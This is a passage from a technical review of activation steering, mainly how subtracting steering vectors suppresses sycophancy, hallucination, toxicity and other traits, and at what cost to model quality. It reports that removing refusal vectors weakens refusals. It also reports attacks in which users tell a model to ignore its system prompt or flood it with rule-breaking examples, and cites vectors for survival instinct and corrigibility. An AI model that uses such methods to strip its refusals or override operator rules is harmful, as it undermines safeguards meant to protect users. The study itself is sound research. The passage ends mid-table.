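| idiotic | −3 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.92 |

At α = −1, a neutral word mostly replaces the flattery. By α = −3, the model is almost certain to insult the user. "Unusual" and "unhealthy" both become more likely at first and then less likely, and "unhealthy" peaks later because its M is lower.

The slope of each curve explains the pattern. As α changes, P(t) changes at the rate

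P(t) × (M(t) − average M)

where the average runs over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Further subtraction helps a token as long as its M is below the average. But subtraction also shifts probability towards tokens with a low M, so the average keeps falling. Once it drops below a token's own M, that token starts to lose.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this happens in general. As α increases, each token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except for the tokens with the highest and lowest M, whose probabilities only rise or only fall. Tokens of the steered concept peak at a higher α than the others. A peak can lie on either side of zero, so some tokens' probabilities fall from the start of the subtraction.

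At extreme negative α, the tokens with the lowest M get all the probability. Neutral words have an M near zero, so they lose their probability along with the flattering words. Subtracting an anti-expert's logits overshoots in the same way. A plausibility threshold could exclude "idiotic" here, but only if the operator also ran the unsteered model to find out which tokens it gives high probability.

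The average M in the example starts at about 1.4, so by the slope formula, weak subtraction would at first make a rare, milder compliment with an M of 1 more likely. In a context that is already sycophantic, a small negative weight can therefore replace strong flattery with weaker flattery. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that in one version of their model, when the context is unrelated to the concept, subtraction makes every token of the concept less likely from the start.

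The total probability of the concept is simpler. If F is the combined probability of all its tokens, the log-odds of the concept, log(F / (1 − F)), change with α at a rate equal to

average M among the concept's tokens − average M among all other tokens

In this model the first average is always positive and the second never is, so subtraction always makes the concept less likely. Plotted against α, F follows an S-shaped curve. A third concept, with neither the highest nor the lowest M among its tokens, loses all its probability at extreme strengths of either sign. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this as a return to the unsteered value, but their formula gives zero.)

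They also calculated the effect on cross-entropy, the average surprise at ordinary text, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For small strengths, the increase is approximately

½ × α² × (average variance of M)

Doubling a small strength thus quadruples the harm, and the sign makes no difference. A vector that affects all the likely tokens about equally does little harm, because the variance is low. The formula predicts that any steering makes the model worse because it assumes perfect training, so no change could improve the model's predictions.

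### Tests on eleven models

Real transformers differ from the simple model at extreme strengths. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, and so does the final step before the logits. Once αv is much larger than everything else in the running total, rescaling leaves almost nothing but the direction of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach fixed values that depend on v and its sign but not on the prompt. The model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user has asked, though these needn't concentrate on the few tokens with the lowest M, and cross-entropy levels off.

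They tested the theory on eleven models, from a single-layer model with 9 million parameters to Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion and a Qwen model with 8 billion. The twelve concepts included joy, evil, medicine and sycophancy. For each vector they averaged the activations over 500 texts that expressed the concept and over 500 that didn't.

Most of the tracked tokens rose and then fall as the strength increased. At α = 200, the most likely tokens under the sycophancy vector included "brilliant", "admiring" and "impeccable". Six other concepts were also tested at α = −200, and none of the tokens tracked there was related to the concept. That fits the prediction that strong subtraction produces something other than neutral text. It doesn't mean that subtracting joy produces misery, because in most of these tests the comparison texts were samples that the model wrote from an empty prompt.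 The negative end of the vector therefore represented text in general, not the opposite of joy.

The prediction about which tokens win at high strengths held only when the researchers steered the last layer. When they steered middle layers, the vector still passed through later layers, and the winning tokens generally did not have the most extreme M.

The researchers described the S-shaped curve for the whole concept as "more often true than false". They had Gemma 3 12B judge whether sampled texts expressed the concept, and told it that a single related word was enough, even in a text that made no sense. The curves therefore measure a concept's presence regardless of the text's quality. When they steered a small Gemma model towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Better instructions for the judge removed much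 of the false peak. Curves were also less regular for lying than for joy, and less regular when the researchers steered early layers.

The cross-entropy results were the most consistent. For every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 and levelled off at large positive and negative strengths.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps cross-entropy under a chosen limit. Since the peaks depend on the context, they also suggest adapting the strength to each prompt.

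### A steady shift in the odds

Within a moderate range, the effect of steering on a whole behaviour follows a simple rule. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". They counted how often its yes-or-no answers matched a persona, such as a narcissist or a person who believes that life has no meaning. They varied the strength m of a vector made by Contrastive Activation Addition, and also the number N of example answers from the persona that came before the question. They then fitted the formula

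log-odds of a matching answer = b + am + γN^k

where a, b, γ and k are constants for each persona, and k is less than 1. On strengths that they had left out of the fitting, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour, averaged over five personas.

The same shift in log-odds changes a probability by very different amounts depending on the starting probability. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds lowers a probability of 50% to 12% and one of 90% to 55%, but one of 99% only to 93%. So a negative weight that seems to work well on borderline prompts may have little visible effect where the model is nearly certain to misbehave.

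The formula also implies that enough examples in the prompt can cancel a negative weight. Because k is less than 1, each new example adds less than the one before, so doubling the strength of the subtraction more than doubles the extra examples needed to cancel it. The model's behaviour can change suddenly around the number of examples at which the persona's answers become more likely than not. Bigelow and colleagues used the formula to predict this number, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed values.

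These results fit the S-shaped curve in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, but not its fixed list of bonuses and penalties. The matching answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that always made "yes" more likely would have produced more matching answers on one half and fewer on the other. The vector must have affected the same token differently in different contexts, which is possible because the later layers combine it with the rest of the text.

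The straight line held only for strengths between −3 and 3 with three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 with the other two. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula describes averages over many questions, so it can't be used to predict whether the vector will work on a particular one.

### When one direction is not enough

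Sycophancy itself doesn't always follow the rule. On multiple-choice questions, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability of the sycophantic answer:

| Model | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding the vector and subtracting it both lowered sycophancy. If the vector simply shifted the log-odds, reversing the sign would reverse the effect. The fall at α = 1 may be partly noise because there were only 50 test questions, but both models showed it. For most of the other behaviours the researchers tested, adding the behaviour's vector increased it and subtracting the vector reduced it, as expected.

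One explanation is that "sycophancy" covers several different behaviours. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates agreeing with a user's factual errors from agreeing with a user's opinions, and makes a vector for each. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, either vector controlled both kinds, and the rate of sycophancy changed almost linearly with the vector's strength. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the opinion vector changed sycophancy about opinions by 59 percentage points over the range of strengths, but changed sycophancy about facts by only 11 points, and much less regularly. Even the factual vector changed sycophancy about facts by only 22 points. An operator who tests a vector only on opinions could therefore greatly overestimate how much it changes agreement with factual errors.

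A model can also represent a concept in a form that no single direction captures. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) divides 24 groups of concepts into those that a linear readout can detect and those that only a small neural network can. Vectors made from average differences worked for the first kind and had no effect on the second. In a Gemma model and an OLMo model, steering worked only at late layers, where the linear readout also worked. The proposed explanation, which resembles Taimeskhanov and colleagues' derivation, is that a vector's effect depends on what the output matrix does to it, so a direction that separates two sets of activations may hardly affect the logits.

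*Curveball Steering* (2026) moves activations along a curved path instead of a straight line. On two small models, this helped most where the activations lay along a strongly curved surface. There, a long straight step can leave the region that the model normally uses, even if a short step in the same direction would stay inside it.

Operators can check for some of these problems before steering. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality with Llama 2 7B Chat. Earlier work had found that steering worked on some of these sets and failed on others, and that a vector with the right average effect could still have the opposite effect on individual questions. Braun found two warning signs in the data used to make the vector. Steering was less reliable when the differences between the paired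 activations pointed in different directions, because their average then represents none of them well, and when the positive and negative activations overlapped along the steering vector.

Changing the wording of the prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven ways of writing them, which produced vectors with noticeably different directions for the same behaviour. The vectors worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that some behaviours are hard to steer with any single vector.

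## How well activation steering suppresses a behaviour, and what it costs

When a single steering vector does suppress a behaviour, the operator still has to find out what else it changes. A model that has stopped flattering people may also recall fewer facts, do worse at maths or ramble, and no single test detects all of these problems.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents an automated way to make a steering vector for a character trait, given only the trait's name and a description. A program generates prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, then computes the vector from the model's activations in the two sets of responses. The researchers focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

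The researchers tested the vectors on traits that fine-tuning had caused. Training on mistaken answers to maths questions, for example, unexpectedly led to evil, sycophantic and invented answers. Subtracting a trait's vector while the fine-tuned model wrote reversed the change, but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The researchers then tried adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it before using the model. This limited the trait with little or no loss on MMLU. Anthropic calls the method preventative steering and compares it to a vaccine.

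Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two methods on a more ordinary kind of fine-tuning. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after the end of its original training data. Training of this kind can increase hallucination, because new facts and invented ones are both things the model would not previously have written. Each method brought hallucination back down to its baseline level, but subtraction cost much more of the new knowledge:

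| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | New facts answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6 |
| After fine-tuning | 93 |
| Vector subtracted after fine-tuning | 37 |
| Vector added during fine-tuning | 79 |

Subtraction removed nearly two-thirds of what the model had learned, while preventative steering removed about a sixth. Subtraction also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, but preventative steering left it intact. The hallucination vector probably represents, in part, a tendency to state things the model has low confidence in, which would include newly learned facts.

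### Why adding a trait can keep it from forming

Fine-tuning on answers that express a trait can make those answers more likely by shifting the model's activations towards the trait. Anthropic's explanation is that the added vector already supplies this shift, so the parameters need to change less to produce it.

Suppose fitting the training data requires a shift of s along the trait's direction, and the operator adds the vector at strength α during fine-tuning. The parameters then need to supply only s − α, which remains after the operator removes the vector. If s is 3, the remaining shift is 3 without the vector, 1 at α = 2 and −1 at α = 4. At α = 4, the model has less of the trait than it had before fine-tuning.

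On this account, preventative steering is also a kind of subtraction, made in the parameters during training. This fits what Chen and Arditi also found when they applied the method while fine-tuning on correct medical answers. Those answers don't encourage any of the three traits, so s is about zero and the remaining shift should be negative. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from low scores to about zero, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

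One likely reason preventative steering has smaller side effects than subtracting the vector afterwards is that trained parameters can adapt the adjustment to each text, as with contrastive weight steering. The arithmetic doesn't explain the difference, since both methods leave s − α.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues had less success at preventing traits in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They fine-tuned three models on data that encourage sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores to 89–100%. At the highest strength they tried, preventative steering still left sycophancy at 28–76% and hallucination at 70–95%. This may be largely because they steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer.

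MMLU scores and coherence stayed almost constant in these tests, but the models complied with fewer harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the hallucination data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 72% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. Preventative steering with the hallucination vector cut this to 4%, and cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate from 61% to 22%. Most of the drop came at steering strengths where hallucination was still above 96%, so the vector affected refusals more than hallucination.

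That change was welcome because fine-tuning had apparently weakened the refusals. The sycophancy vector's effect was less clear. On Llama, compliance with HarmBench requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on another safety test fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so differences this small may be noise.

They also subtracted the vectors from the original models, without fine-tuning. This pushed both traits below 6% on all three models, usually with coherence above 89%. But when they subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama at the highest strength, coherence fell to 40%. These models started with trait scores of only 4% to 34%, so the results can't show whether subtraction would have worked better than prevention on the fine-tuned models.

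### Setting a limit on the damage first

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, began with a limit on the damage and looked for the strongest steering that stayed within it. The study covers four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It uses Contrastive Activation Addition to make vectors for seven behaviours:

- sycophancy
- refusal
- hallucination
- corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown)
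- survival instinct
- preferring immediate rewards to larger, later ones
- coordinating with other AI systems

With both signs, that makes 56 cases. The procedure for each was as follows:

1. Compute the vector from one set of questions, and use a second set to choose the layer where it changes the behaviour most.
2. Try strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in the chosen direction, and measure accuracy on MMLU and on multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.
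3. Reject any strength that may lower accuracy on any of the three tests by more than the cap, judging by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.
4. From the remaining strengths, keep the one that changes the behaviour most. If none remains, leave the model unsteered.
5. Fix the layer and strength, then check both the behaviour and the three abilities on fresh questions.

Raj ran this with caps of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points:

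| Cap on lost accuracy | Cases left unsteered | Cases steered | Held up on fresh questions | Share of steered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

To pass, a setting had to change the behaviour in the intended direction and keep all three abilities within the cap. Controlling the behaviour was easier than showing that this did little harm. Under the 1-point cap, the behaviour changed as intended in 23 of the 24 steered cases, but the abilities stayed within the cap in only 9.

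Raj acknowledges that the 1-point cap is partly a test of statistical precision. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The true loss is zero, but the confidence interval includes losses of up to about 1.1 points, so the procedure would reject the setting. Raj's tests had 1,172 to 1,500 questions each, so some rejected settings may have been harmless.

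The results also differed between models, so an operator can't assume that a safe setting for one model will be safe for another. Under the 3-point cap, 12 of 14 settings held up for Qwen2.5 and 8 of 14 for Mistral. Under the 1-point cap, Mistral did best, with 4 of its 5 settings holding up, while all 3 of Llama 2's failed.

Across the 109 different settings that the procedure selected, steering had a moderate effect, changing the probability of the relevant answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and nor did random vectors that Raj had scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The change in behaviour therefore depends on the vector's direction and isn't a by-product of general disruption.

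### Damage outside the protected tests

Raj then used the settings chosen under the 3-point cap to test abilities that the cap did not cover. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10.2 percentage points on average. This test had only 64 questions, so each counts for 1.6 points, and only 14 of the 56 individual falls were clearly larger than the margin of error. The average is stronger evidence than any single case, but it still depends on the same 64 questions.

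Maths scores may have fallen more than scores on the protected multiple-choice tests because errors can accumulate over a written solution. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose, by 6.6% on average and by more at higher steering strengths.

Steering also changed behaviours other than the one it targeted. Raj scaled each of the seven vectors to a fifth of the typical activation length, applied it at seven depths in each model, and measured the other six behaviours. Vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to push each other's behaviours the same way, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.29). How closely two vectors aligned was almost uncorrelated with the size of the effect (0.04). Wang and colleagues had also found, in robots, that the angle between task vectors didn't predict which other tasks would suffer.

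These side effects peaked about 42% of the way through the layers, where they averaged 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 at other depths. In the Llama and Mistral models, this was also the best depth for steering most of the seven behaviours. Steering at another layer might reduce the side effects but would often weaken the intended effect too.

Raj also tested whether subtracting a sycophancy vector works on subjects that its training questions didn't cover. One vector came from questions about language-technology research and another from questions about politics, and Raj tested each on the other subject. Subtraction clearly reduced sycophancy in six of eight cases, while addition clearly increased it in only three. With Mistral, however, subtracting the research vector slightly increased sycophancy about politics.

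### From multiple choice to free writing

The main experiment measured behaviour by which of two prepared answers the model chose. To test whether the effects carried over to ordinary replies, Raj had each model answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. Raj then had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the replies from 0 to 4, without telling it which model had written them or whether that model had been steered.

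| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Subtracting the steering vector cut sycophancy by about 40%. This is better evidence than Panickssery and colleagues' earlier result, because their model already scored near the bottom of the scale. Subtracting the vector also reduced refusal, but by less.

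Hallucination rose whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. But on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, subtracting the same vector made false answers less likely in three of the four models. This may be because subtraction makes the model less likely to accept a false statement but also worse at recalling true ones. Recall matters little when the correct answer is among the options. Chen and Arditi reduced hallucination in written answers, but they computed their vector from whole responses, while Raj used the activation at the answer letter.

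Free writing also showed that a steered model may not stop writing, a failure that multiple-choice tests can't detect. When Raj subtracted the refusal vector from Llama 3.1, the model was still writing after 4,096 tokens on 7 of the 24 prompts. With the hallucination vector added, this happened on 5 prompts. Raj excluded these prompts before the rating, so the scores in the table omit the worst failures. All the ratings came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Raj did not compare them with human judgements.

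### Asymmetry between adding and subtracting

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) directly compared adding persona vectors with subtracting them. The researchers made vectors for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and helplessness in the same Qwen and Llama models that Anthropic's researchers used. GPT-4.1-mini rated the text's coherence from 0 to 100. Strong enough steering in either direction reduced coherence, but coherence fell at lower strengths and more steeply when they added the vector than when they subtracted it, for all six traits in both models.

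They explain this by how close the resulting text is to what the model normally writes. Each vector represents the difference between a strong trait and a neutral style, so subtracting it mostly moves the model towards neutral text, while adding it leads to extreme text that the model rarely produces.

If that is right, the advantage depends less on the sign of the weight than on what is normal for the model. Chat models normally refuse harmful requests, so subtracting refusal moves a model away from its normal behaviour, which may be why Llama 3.1 failed to stop writing in Raj's test. Subtraction can also overshoot the neutral style, as it probably did when Tang and colleagues removed hallucination from Llama and coherence fell to 40%.

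The asymmetry doesn't necessarily contradict Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, in which small positive and negative strengths do equal harm, because that theory concerns cross-entropy on ordinary text, while Izawa and colleagues measured the coherence of what the steered model wrote. Izawa and colleagues also measured perplexity, which in Qwen rose by similar amounts in both directions.

A strength chosen for adding a trait may not suit subtracting it. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains vectors and their strengths together, but only for adding concepts. It notes that suppression would need a separately trained strength.

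Izawa and colleagues' results also suggest that a stable MMLU score gives little assurance that a steered model can still write coherently. Steering changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Scores on a test of following precise formatting instructions fell somewhat, but only at higher strengths than coherence did.

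Izawa and colleagues reduced the loss of coherence by steering a smaller part of the model. Each attention layer contains several heads, which process earlier tokens in parallel. In both models, three heads in a single layer contributed most to every trait. They gave the models a prompt that called for a trait, then subtracted the trait's vector from the output of those three heads alone. In Llama, this gave a better combination of suppression and coherence for all six traits than steering the running total or the whole attention layer. In two larger models, such heads were spread over several layers, so operators may find them harder to isolate.

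### Suppressing a habit of reasoning

Negative steering can also target how a model reasons. Models that write out long reasoning often check a conclusion several times, which takes time and may be unnecessary. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this repeated checking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

They obtained their vector from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Theirs uses 50 directions at a time out of 65,536. Each direction, called a feature, ideally represents a single concept, so it should contain less unrelated material than an average difference between two kinds of text. Fang and colleagues picked a feature for checking a conclusion by another method or with particular cases, and subtracted it at every token.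 They measured the effect on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school maths competition:

| | Unsteered | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per response | 13 | 9 |
| Length of reasoning (tokens) | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Accuracy | 0.467 | 0.433 |

The number of checks fell by 30% and the reasoning became 14% shorter. Accuracy fell by the equivalent of one of the competition's 30 problems, which could easily be due to chance. Fang and colleagues nevertheless suspect that constant subtraction removes useful checks along with unnecessary ones, and suggest applying it more selectively.

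Their choice of layer may also make the result harder to interpret. They subtracted the feature at the last layer, where a vector acts almost directly on the logits. They had selected features partly for raising the logits of words typical of a habit, which in this case were "another", "example", "case" and "approach". Subtracting the feature therefore directly lowers the logits of some of these words, so the model may sometimes have still carried out a check, but in different words that made it harder to recognise.

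### Adding a different trait instead

Subtracting an unwanted trait doesn't specify what should replace it, which was also the weakness of using an anti-expert alone. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tests an alternative for sycophancy, using vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge that other researchers had computed without sycophancy in mind.

According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the vectors for doubting and scrutinising roles achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-made sycophancy vector did. The steered models remained accurate when the user was right, so they had not simply become contrary. The role vectors pointed in largely different directions from the sycophancy vector, which suggests that a model can become less sycophantic without directly subtracting sycophancy. This may be useful when there is no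 usable direction to subtract, as the paper found for giving in to user pushback in the two small models it examined.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) compares strengthening with weakening by scaling individual numbers in the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat. On questions about cause and effect, strengthening the most useful numbers raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.8%, while weakening the least useful raised it only to 71.6%. Strengthening also did better than weakening on two other tests, but only by 2.2 and 0.2 points. This is only indirect evidence about negative weights, because a number that contributes little to a task doesn't necessarily represent an unwanted behaviour.

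### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An operator who wants to suppress a behaviour could also write an instruction or fine-tune the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering with both alternatives on Gemma-2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested adding hundreds of concepts, such as a particular subject or type of word, to the models' answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the request and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

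| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three versions) | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| Best steering vector, trained for the purpose | 0.543 |
| Vector made from average differences | 0.239 |

Vectors made from average differences were among the best methods for detecting a concept in text, but were poor at making the model write about it. A direction can therefore reliably indicate a behaviour without being an effective way to control it.

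Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that how well steering compares with prompting depends on the behaviour. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, again only by adding vectors. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. For misbehaviour such as sycophancy and manipulation, steering scored 71.3 and prompting 69.4. When the model had to imitate a public figure such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1, probably because the vector couldn't supply the necessary knowledge.

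Steering therefore affected the kinds of traits operators most often want to suppress. But across all 50 behaviours, it lowered the answers' relevance to 44 and their coherence to 49, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompting. If Izawa and colleagues are right about the asymmetry, subtracting the same vectors would usually harm the answers less.

Suppression itself was the subject of a later study by some of the same researchers. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained each vector to work in both directions. Adding it should make an answer that contains the concept more likely than an ordinary one, and removing it should have the opposite effect. During training, they removed the vector with a one-sided form of directional ablation:

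h_new = h − max(0, v̂·h)v̂

This removes the activation's component along the vector only when that component is positive. For a sycophancy vector, it would remove flattery and leave disagreement unchanged.

To test suppression, the researchers rewrote ordinary requests so that the answers would naturally include a concept, then subtracted a multiple of the concept's vector. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write a system prompt telling the model to avoid the concept. The scores again run from 0 to 2, but leaving the concept out now raises them. The Gemma-2 figures are ranges because they tested two layers.

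| Model | Prompting | Vector trained in the usual way | Vector trained in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.40 | 0.94 to 1.21 | 0.93 to 1.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.43 to 1.45 | 0.86 to 1.15 | 0.83 to 1.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.30 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.26 | 0.94 | 1.03 |

Prompting outperformed steering on every model. Training in both directions helped only on the two larger models, where it closed less than half of the gap to prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, suggest treating a prompt as a form of activation steering that the model carries out itself, and try to build vectors that imitate it. On this view, prompting may do better because the model, unlike a fixed vector, can adjust its response to an instruction at each token.

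The ranking changes when users try to get round the restriction. Wu, Yu and colleagues took 20 rules whose violation a program can check, and had users explicitly tell the model to ignore its system prompt. They tried placing the operator's instruction both before and after the user's message:

| Model | Instruction before the message | Instruction after the message | Vector trained in both directions |
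|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

The larger model was more vulnerable with an instruction in either position. The researchers think this is because it is better at following instructions, including the user's instruction to disregard the operator. A vector isn't part of the text, so the user can't simply tell the model to ignore it.

Another attack filled the prompt with examples of a model breaking the rule. On Gemma-3-12B, subtracting the vector worked much better than an instruction before the message and about as well as one after it, but the model sometimes revealed the instruction when it came after the message. Subtracting the vector has limits too, since Bigelow and colleagues' formula implies that enough examples can cancel a negative weight.

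Neither study compares subtraction with fine-tuning as a way to suppress a concept. Fierro and Roger's contrastive edits to the parameters, which rely on fine-tuning, reduced sycophancy more than activation steering did. But fine-tuning requires a new round of training for each change.

A prompt is usually the better choice when an operator's users are cooperative. It suppresses concepts more effectively, preserves the quality of the text and works without access to the model's internals. The case for steering is stronger when users try to override instructions, or when fine-tuning has already introduced a trait and the operator can't repeat the training. Steering also adds little to the running time. When Fang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 100 science questions, a steering vector increased the total time from 329 to 353 seconds, about 7%.

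## Several steering vectors at once, and changes in behaviours nobody targeted

An operator often has more than one goal, such as making a model less sycophantic while keeping it friendly. The operator can request both in one sentence of a prompt, but steering needs a separate vector and strength for each goal, and the vectors can interfere with one another. Even a single vector usually affects behaviours the operator didn't intend to change.

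### When two vectors overlap

Take two steering vectors with a length of one, s for sycophancy and f for friendliness. Their overlap is the product s·f, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point the same way. Subtracting 2s from an activation h changes its component along f by

f·(h − 2s) − f·h = −2(s·f)

If the cosine is 0.5, this comes to −1, so removing 2 units of sycophancy also removes 1 unit of friendliness. (In two dimensions, s could be (1, 0) and f (0.5, 0.87).)

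To keep the friendliness, the operator can add a multiple of each vector, as + bf, and solve for both coefficients together. Sycophancy should change by −2 and friendliness by 0:

a + 0.5b = −2

0.5a + b = 0

The solution is a = −2.67 and b = 1.33. The operator has to subtract more sycophancy than planned and add some friendliness back. The same calculation works for suppressing two overlapping behaviours, where simply subtracting both vectors overshoots:

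| Aim | Coefficient of s | Coefficient of f | Change along s | Change along f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce s by 2, ignoring f | −2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Reduce s by 2, keeping f | −2.67 | 1.33 | −2 | 0 |
| Reduce both by 2, ignoring the overlap | −2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Reduce both by 2, allowing for it | −1.33 | −1.33 | −2 | −2 |

The correction moves the activation further when the vectors point in similar directions. At a cosine of 0.9, keeping f constant requires coefficients of −10.5 and 9.5, and the activation moves by 4.6 units instead of 2.

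The equations also control the two components only at the layer where the operator steers. Later layers can lower the friendliness again and may represent it along a different direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which steering vectors still interfered with each other after researchers made them orthogonal (at right angles). Formulas over logits avoid this problem because no layers come after the logits.

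### Setting the strength at each token

The right strength also varies as the text develops. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered Mistral 7B towards other languages, formal or informal style, and safe or unsafe answers in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. In one example, they asked for two types of desert biome and steered towards Italian. When they steered only the first token, the model wrote "Due", Italian for "two", and then continued in English, producing "Due to the arid climate". Steering every token at a strength of 4 produced nonsense made of Italian words. Lowering the strength steadily through the answer worked better, but the best starting strength differed between properties.

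Their method, dynamic activation composition, resets each vector's strength at every token:

1. It predicts the next token without steering, and again with the vector at a strength of 2.
2. It keeps only the tokens that are most likely in either prediction, and rescales their probabilities.
3. It sets the strength to the KL divergence of the unsteered probabilities from the steered ones, up to a maximum of 2.

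Suppose the unsteered model gives an English word a probability of 0.9 and an Italian word 0.1, and strong steering swaps these probabilities. The divergence is 1.76, so the program steers strongly. A few words later, the unsteered model may already give Italian a probability of 0.95, which steering raises to 0.98. The divergence is then 0.02, and the steering almost stops.

Scalena and colleagues steered outputs toward each of four languages and, at the same time, toward either unsafe or informal text. Their method gave the best balance between control and fluency in most cases, and the steering strengths usually fell sharply after the first few tokens.

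These combinations only added properties. The researchers tried negative weights on one property at a time, without the dynamic rule. At α = −1, subtracting unsafety made the model's text less unsafe than it was without steering, and subtracting formality made it less formal. Subtracting a language led to very high perplexity, which Scalena and colleagues attribute to a language having no opposite. The dynamic rule might make such failures worse, because it responds to any large change in the predictions and would therefore set a high strength for a subtraction that breaks the text.

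### GCAV: a weight for each input

A classifier can check more directly whether an activation needs changing. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one at each layer on activations from about 100 pairs of prompts, such as requests for insulting and polite comments. The classifier computes a score, w·h + b, from the activation h and converts it into the probability that the answer will contain the concept. The steering vector is w rescaled to a length of one.

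To remove a concept, their method, GCAV, makes the smallest change that brings this probability down to a chosen limit p₀. If the probability is already below p₀, it does nothing. Otherwise it adds the vector with the weight

ε = (log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) − b − w·h) / |w|

where |w| is the length of w. With a limit of 12% and |w| = 2, an activation with a probability of 98% gets a weight of −3, and one with a probability of 50% gets −1.

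To steer several concepts at once, GCAV seeks the weights with the smallest total size that keep every unwanted concept below an upper limit and every wanted concept above a lower limit. Each condition is a linear inequality in the weights, so this is the two-vector calculation with limits instead of exact targets, and it accounts for overlap between the vectors in the same way. But it protects only the concepts the operator lists.

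Zhang and colleagues tested suppression on 1,000 highly toxic prompts. The table gives average toxicity, with perplexity in brackets. For only one of the two versions of GCAV, the researchers checked that the training prompts had produced the intended kind of answer.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.181 (13.7) | 0.415 (6.2) |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 0.191 (60.0) | 0.445 (4.3) |
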